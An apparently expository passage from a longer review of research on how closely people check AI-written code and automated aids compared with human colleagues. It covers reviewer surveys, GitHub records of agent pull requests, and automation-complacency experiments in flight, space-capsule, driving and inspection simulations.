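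The drop in requests for clarification shows how the choice of checks can depend on what is available. A human author can usually explain why she wrote a line, but the person who prompted an AI may not know, so the reviewer has to test the code herself instead of asking a quick question. This may also explain part of the rise in blocking, because a question that a colleague could answer in a minute remains unresolved. In the first section, checking a machine seemed likely to be easier than checking a person, since a machine can't resent it, but in code review it may often be harder.

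The answers about reasoning are harder to reconcile. Respondents were more likely to say that reasoning through the critical cases would convince them to approve an AI's code, but less likely to say that they simulated its logic mentally. The first question was about what is sufficient for approval, and the second was about what reviewers do along the way. Still, it is hard to reason through critical cases without imagining what the code does. Some respondents may have been describing the standard they wanted to meet more than what they usually do.

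The questionnaire could also have exaggerated the contrast. It always asked about the human version first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could see that the researchers were interested in a difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey with the same question order and therefore treats its differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The survey asked practitioners how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For added tests, 81 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones, and 39 were more willing. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing and 21 more willing. Automated tests can miss an accidental change in behaviour, so reviewers have more reason to want an explanation for refactoring. The extra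 reluctance towards AI did not vary significantly with reviewing experience.

Even without these biases, the surveys and Singh and colleagues' experiment could differ. The experiment changed only the label, while survey respondents were thinking of AI-written changes they had seen at work, which may be larger, harder to discuss and less suited to the project. Among the 158 people who told Rahman and colleagues that approving AI changes was harder, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its constraints, and 26.6% mentioned the size or number of changes. A reviewer can have good reasons to be stricter with such changes and still judge identical code the same way regardless of its label.

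### What reviewers leave on record

Public software repositories record comments and approvals, so researchers can compare what reviewers say with at least some of what they do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review. Including those reviewed only by other AI systems, 84.0% showed no sign of human review.

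These figures make it sound as though people hardly watch AI at all, but many human-written changes get no visible human review either. The comparison is fairer within repositories that contain both kinds of change:

| | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Visible human participation | 30.12% | 30.83% |
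| Reviewed only by people, as a share of reviewed changes | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Human review comments per change | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People took part about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the change. The low overall figure for agents comes mainly from the other repositories, where people visibly took part in only about 10% of agents' changes (calculated by subtracting one set of counts from the other). Perhaps in many of those projects one person prompts the agent, looks at the result privately and merges it.

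People did write fewer review comments on the agents' changes. The last row, calculated from Duma and colleagues' totals, leaves out comments that give instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test. A reviewer might well write such a comment after reading the code carefully. Including these comments narrows the gap, raising the figures to 0.60 for agents and 0.75 for people.

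These records don't necessarily contradict the survey, although reviewers who say they demand more of AI could be expected to comment on its work more often, not less. The checks that increased in the survey, such as running code and rewriting logic, needn't leave a comment. Duma and colleagues stress that maintainers can also read a change without leaving any trace. The comments they counted as human review include brief ones like "done" and "thanks", so a comment doesn't prove careful reading.

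Decisions to accept or reject a change don't settle the question either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies in which projects accepted agents' changes less often than people's, and others in which they accepted changes from Claude and Codex more often. It also notes that a quick merge could mean confidence or a superficial review.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Hindi and colleagues, 2026) found that most rejected agent changes were closed without a comment on any specific line. A change with no such comments may therefore have been rejected rather than approved without examination.

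*Reviewing Beyond the Change* also cites a more controlled comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged changes made with Claude Code less often than human-written changes by the same authors in the same projects. This rules out the explanation that people who use AI are worse programmers, but the code itself still differed. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through more rounds for AI-generated code. Reviewers may have looked harder, or the code may have had more problems.

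The records also don't reliably show who wrote the code. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 supposedly human changes because bots or AI agents had produced them, and a programmer who pastes in AI-written code without mentioning it would still count as a human author. If reviewers can't tell who wrote the code either, they can't adjust their checking to the source.

A software company could separate the effect of knowing who wrote a change from the effect of the code itself by hiding the author of some changes, chosen at random. It could then record which files reviewers opened, which tests they ran and which faults appeared after release. If reviewers who knew that an AI had written a change ran more tests but missed just as many faults as those who didn't know, they would be watching the AI more closely without catching more of its faults.

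## Missed failures: when operators stop checking a machine

The reviewers who looked longer at AI-labelled code were using an unfamiliar tool and had at most 40 minutes of work. Operators in cockpits and control rooms may use the same automated aid for years, and it is nearly always right. Experiments that imitate this situation provide the strongest evidence against the idea that people watch machines closely. Most measure whether operators catch a failure, and some also record where they look or what information they open.

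### Failures in a flight simulation

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three jobs at once on one screen. They tracked a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, both by hand. They also watched four gauges, where an automatic routine usually detected when a pointer drifted out of range and reset it.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and nine (56.25%) in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. When it missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the problem. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two jobs, but also told them that the routine was not completely reliable and they had to catch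 whatever it missed.

Participants with the alternating routine were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a constant routine caught far fewer, even though the two groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without help. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-routine group improved but still did not catch up.

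*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants. A gap in failure detection between constant and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only job, participants detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. They could see the failures, so the trouble came from monitoring the gauges alongside other work.

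In the benchmark from the first section, competing work raises c, the cost of a check. An operator with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by glancing at the gauges, but one who is tracking a moving target may make an error while she looks away. Suppose each malfunction lasts ten seconds, and she notices it if she looks at the gauges during that time. If she looks every 12.5 seconds, she catches 80% of the malfunctions that the routine misses. If she looks every 25 seconds, she catches 40%, even though she is still checking more than twice a minute. A low detection rate therefore doesn't mean that she has stopped looking. Neither report includes gaze data that could show how often participants looked.

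The benchmark also predicts that people should check a routine that misses 44% of malfunctions more than one that misses 12.5%. But within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between the two rates. With 24 people divided among the schedules, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Participants may also have overestimated the weaker routine, because nothing alerted them to the malfunctions they missed. That routine failed seven times per block. Someone who caught 40% of those failures would see nine successes and about three failures, and might think it worked 76% of the time.

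Parasuraman and colleagues use an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer to explain the benefit of alternating reliability. People who keep encountering a device in the same way they first did can settle on a view of it too early. They are less likely to do so if its performance keeps changing.

Deliberately making an aid unreliable to keep operators attentive would make the aid itself miss more malfunctions. The alternating routine caught 72% of malfunctions on average. If operators caught 80% of the rest, together they would catch about 94%. In the experiment, the alternating routine and its operators did better together than a constant routine and its less attentive operators. But an aid that catches 99% of malfunctions would do better even without an operator.

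To keep screeners alert, airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of luggage, as Cymek (2024) describes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. This gives screeners more to find without making the equipment perform worse.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

An aid can fail by giving no advice when the operator needs it or by giving bad advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared these failures in a process-control simulation in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). After several trials with perfect advice, the aid unexpectedly disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A third group never had an aid.

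While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate. When it stopped giving advice, people took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but their accuracy fell much more when its advice was wrong. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effects of missing advice to complacency and those of wrong advice to automation bias. An operator can accept wrong advice without working out the answer herself, which she has to do when the advice is missing.

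One recommendation is for aids to show lower confidence in uncertain situations. This should help if an aid's confidence is lower when it is wrong, but it could make a confident mistake even more persuasive.

Skitka's *Automation* reports experiments on both kinds of failure, which she ran with Kathleen Mosier. In the first, 80 undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a target and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red or when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

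Participants without the aid responded to the six unannounced events 97% of the time. Skitka reports 65% for those with the aid, but their average of 2.44 missed events implies 59%. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The last figure in the third row comes from subtracting the others from the total.

| Type of event | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
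|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct instructions | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave wrong instructions | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Wrong instructions again led to more errors than missing ones. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aid also helped with so many ordinary events that people still did better with it overall. But that overall score counts every event equally, and a pilot who misses one engine fire can't make up for it by correctly reporting 11 more points on a map.

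Participants estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they missed these events. Those who thought that it often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. Feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map correlated with missing more events (.44) and following more wrong instructions (.66). Participants answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain their own behaviour.

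This result complicates the first section's suggestion that operators feel more responsible when their partner is a machine. At least some people seem to feel less responsible because their partner is a machine, which would lower L, the perceived loss from an uncaught error, and make checking seem less worthwhile.

The experiment compared having an automated aid with having none, so it doesn't establish Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to settings with automated aids. If a colleague had called out 94 of the 100 events, participants might have missed the other six just as often.

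### Looking without seeing

Operators can miss a wrong diagnosis even after checking it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. An alarm signalled each fault, and 42 of the students also had an aid that diagnosed the cause. To check the diagnosis, students had to click on individual readings, which appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly which ones each student opened.

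The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students using the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Seven of the students who followed the aid had skipped at least one necessary reading, while the other 11 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that it was wrong.

Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent the same time as before. As in code review, noticing the error may have caused the extra time.

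In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Eleven students accepted it, including five who had opened every reading needed to check the diagnosis. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

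Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a problem for any study that measures monitoring by gaze or by the information people open, because a participant can complete every check without taking in the answer. Some of the extra seconds the code reviewers spent on AI-labelled passages could have been this kind of looking.

Manzey and colleagues explain this inattentive checking with a feedback loop. Each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust, so she puts less effort into the next check. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages her to put in even less. A failure sets off a stronger loop in the opposite direction, but by the time the first one happens, she is no longer checking carefully.

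Their results support only part of this account. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20, so a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make them easier to mislead. In the first experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but they mainly skipped those that were useful but not essential, and still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. If complacency develops through experience in this task, most of it may develop within the first few correct diagnoses.

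Another common idea is that automation helps while it works, but the better it is, the worse its failures are. Wickens (2021) expresses this in the title *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment offers partial support. One version of their aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and a third carried them out once the student approved. Students with the third version did fewer of the most laborious checks and later had more difficulty stabilising the system by hand. But the share who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions (43%, 50% and 36%), and each group had only 14 students.

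### What one failure changes

Operators might pay more attention once they have seen an aid fail. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start. Among the students who then worked with it for two hours, those who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. In the full group, two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

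Letting operators experience failures in training therefore looks like a promising remedy, but it is unclear how long the benefit lasts:

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | Followed it, with an early failure | Followed it, with no early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit was among students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. The numbers are too small to show that the benefit was wearing off, but an employer who relies on a single training session should worry that it might.

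Experience seems to work better than warnings. Manzey and colleagues had told all students to check the aid's diagnoses. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, telling people that they *must* verify the aid's instructions did not reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Explaining the typical errors people make with such aids helped somewhat. Participants who heard this explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. Perhaps people need a wrong instruction to remind them of the lesson.

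After the early failure, students' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. By then they had largely forgiven the aid in their ratings, but they were still wary enough to go on opening nearly all the necessary readings.

In a driving simulator, people returned to their old habits more quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people rode in an automated car and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. They remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. On one of the three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Participants rated their trust eight times per drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded whether they were looking at the video or attending to the drive.

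The first trust rating after a failure was about a third lower than the one before it, whether the failure came early (31%) or late (35%). In the group with early failures, trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully over the following ratings.

Drivers also looked at the road more after the first failure and then less again. By the end, their monitoring did not differ significantly from its starting level. Ebinger and colleagues had expected monitoring to fall more slowly than it rose, but found no such difference. They measured gaze in one-minute periods, so they couldn't tell whether drivers looked back at their videos within seconds of trust beginning to rise.

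Extra monitoring may have lasted longer in the space capsule because of the kind of failure involved. A driver is likely to notice a car swerving into the next lane even if she is watching a video, so she can relax and still expect to notice the next swerve. But an operator has to check a diagnosis to find out whether it is wrong.

Drivers also watched the video less when the risk was higher. They spent 42% of their looking time on it during a sunny drive with reliable automation, and 27% during a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and a threatened loss of half their pay. This fits the benchmark. Drivers still watched the road more than half the time when little seemed likely to go wrong.

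None of these experiments shows that people forgive machines more or less readily than they forgive other people. If a human driver swerved into the next lane, his passenger might watch him for the rest of the journey, or she might accept an apology and go back to her video.

### Two people watching one machine

Airlines and control rooms often have two people watch an automated system in case one misses something. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

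On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, a pair should miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. But pairs did not miss significantly fewer events than people working alone, and did not follow significantly fewer wrong instructions either. One reason could be that the co-pilot also had the multiplication problems to look at.

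People may also try less hard when someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call "social loafing". *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), also by Cymek, tested this in two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who shared the job with a partner made significantly fewer checks than people working alone, and found 25% fewer failures. Even with both partners' results combined, the teams did no better than one person.

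This result is worse than a drop in effort alone would predict. Suppose a person working alone finds 60% of failures, and each partner in a team of two finds 45%. If the partners' misses were independent, the team would find 1 − 0.55² ≈ 70% of them. The partners in the experiments may have tended to miss the same failures, or the team's gain may have been too small to detect.

But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as much as people working alone, and teams found more failures than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes a similar experiment in which participants with a crewmate also checked less unless they expected individual feedback.

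Making each person accountable therefore seems to work well when people share the monitoring, at least over the length of an experiment. It may do less for people who work alone, such as the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the space capsule, because they already have nobody else to leave the checking to.

These experiments show that people may rely on a colleague to watch a machine, but don't compare how closely people watch colleagues and machines. That comparison requires experiments in which people check their partner's own work.

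### Checking after a robot or a colleague

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received the boards after a robot arm had supposedly inspected them and marked the defects. The images were blurred except in a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board the students inspected and for how long.

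The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone (p = .029). The two groups had spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about the same area earlier in the session, and they reported similar effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked less attentively, as in the space capsule.

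Another explanation, which has little to do with robots, is that unmarked defects were rare. People are generally worse at finding things that rarely appear, as Cymek notes in her work on inspection. Students working with the robot had gone through 240 images without seeing an unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout the session. The students with the robot might have missed just as many defects after working with a human inspector who made no mistakes.

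Experiments with human partners suggest that people check less when a colleague is reliable. Cymek describes a study in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had already done so. The second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. In another study, which simulated quality control in a chemical plant, people who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings checked far less themselves.

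Cymek's own experiments used images resembling mammograms, in which participants searched for the letter E. When second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors did. They found no fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms. When the marks were hidden, neither inspector shortened their search. In that condition, pairs together found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone, but spent about twice as long on each image.

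Hiding the first result could also work when the first inspector is a machine. An operator would examine the board herself before seeing the robot's marks, like the students in the soldier task who answered before seeing the detector's result. This gives up much of the time the robot was supposed to save, so it makes most sense where a missed defect would have serious consequences.

The robot and mammogram experiments don't establish that people check robots more closely than colleagues, because they made different comparisons. Students spent no less time on boards that the robot had inspected than people working alone did, while in the mammogram experiment second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors. The mammogram task also put participants under slight time pressure.

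None of these monitoring experiments compares how often people miss a human partner's failures with how often they miss a machine's. Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) in which participants filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a person or with a robot. Participants tended to report the least effort with the robot, but the number of bags they filled and the number they filled incorrectly did not differ between working alone and working with either partner. They weren't checking their partner's work, so the experiment could not measure missed failures.

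The code-review experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer because it recorded how often people accepted incorrect changes labelled as human or AI work. It found no clear effect of the label, but it did not test what happens after a long run of good work by the same author. Researchers could test this with Cymek and colleagues' circuit boards by giving all participants the same marks, which miss the same five defects, and telling half that a robot made the marks and half that an experienced colleague did. If people watch machines more closely, those who believe a robot made the marks should find more of the five defects.
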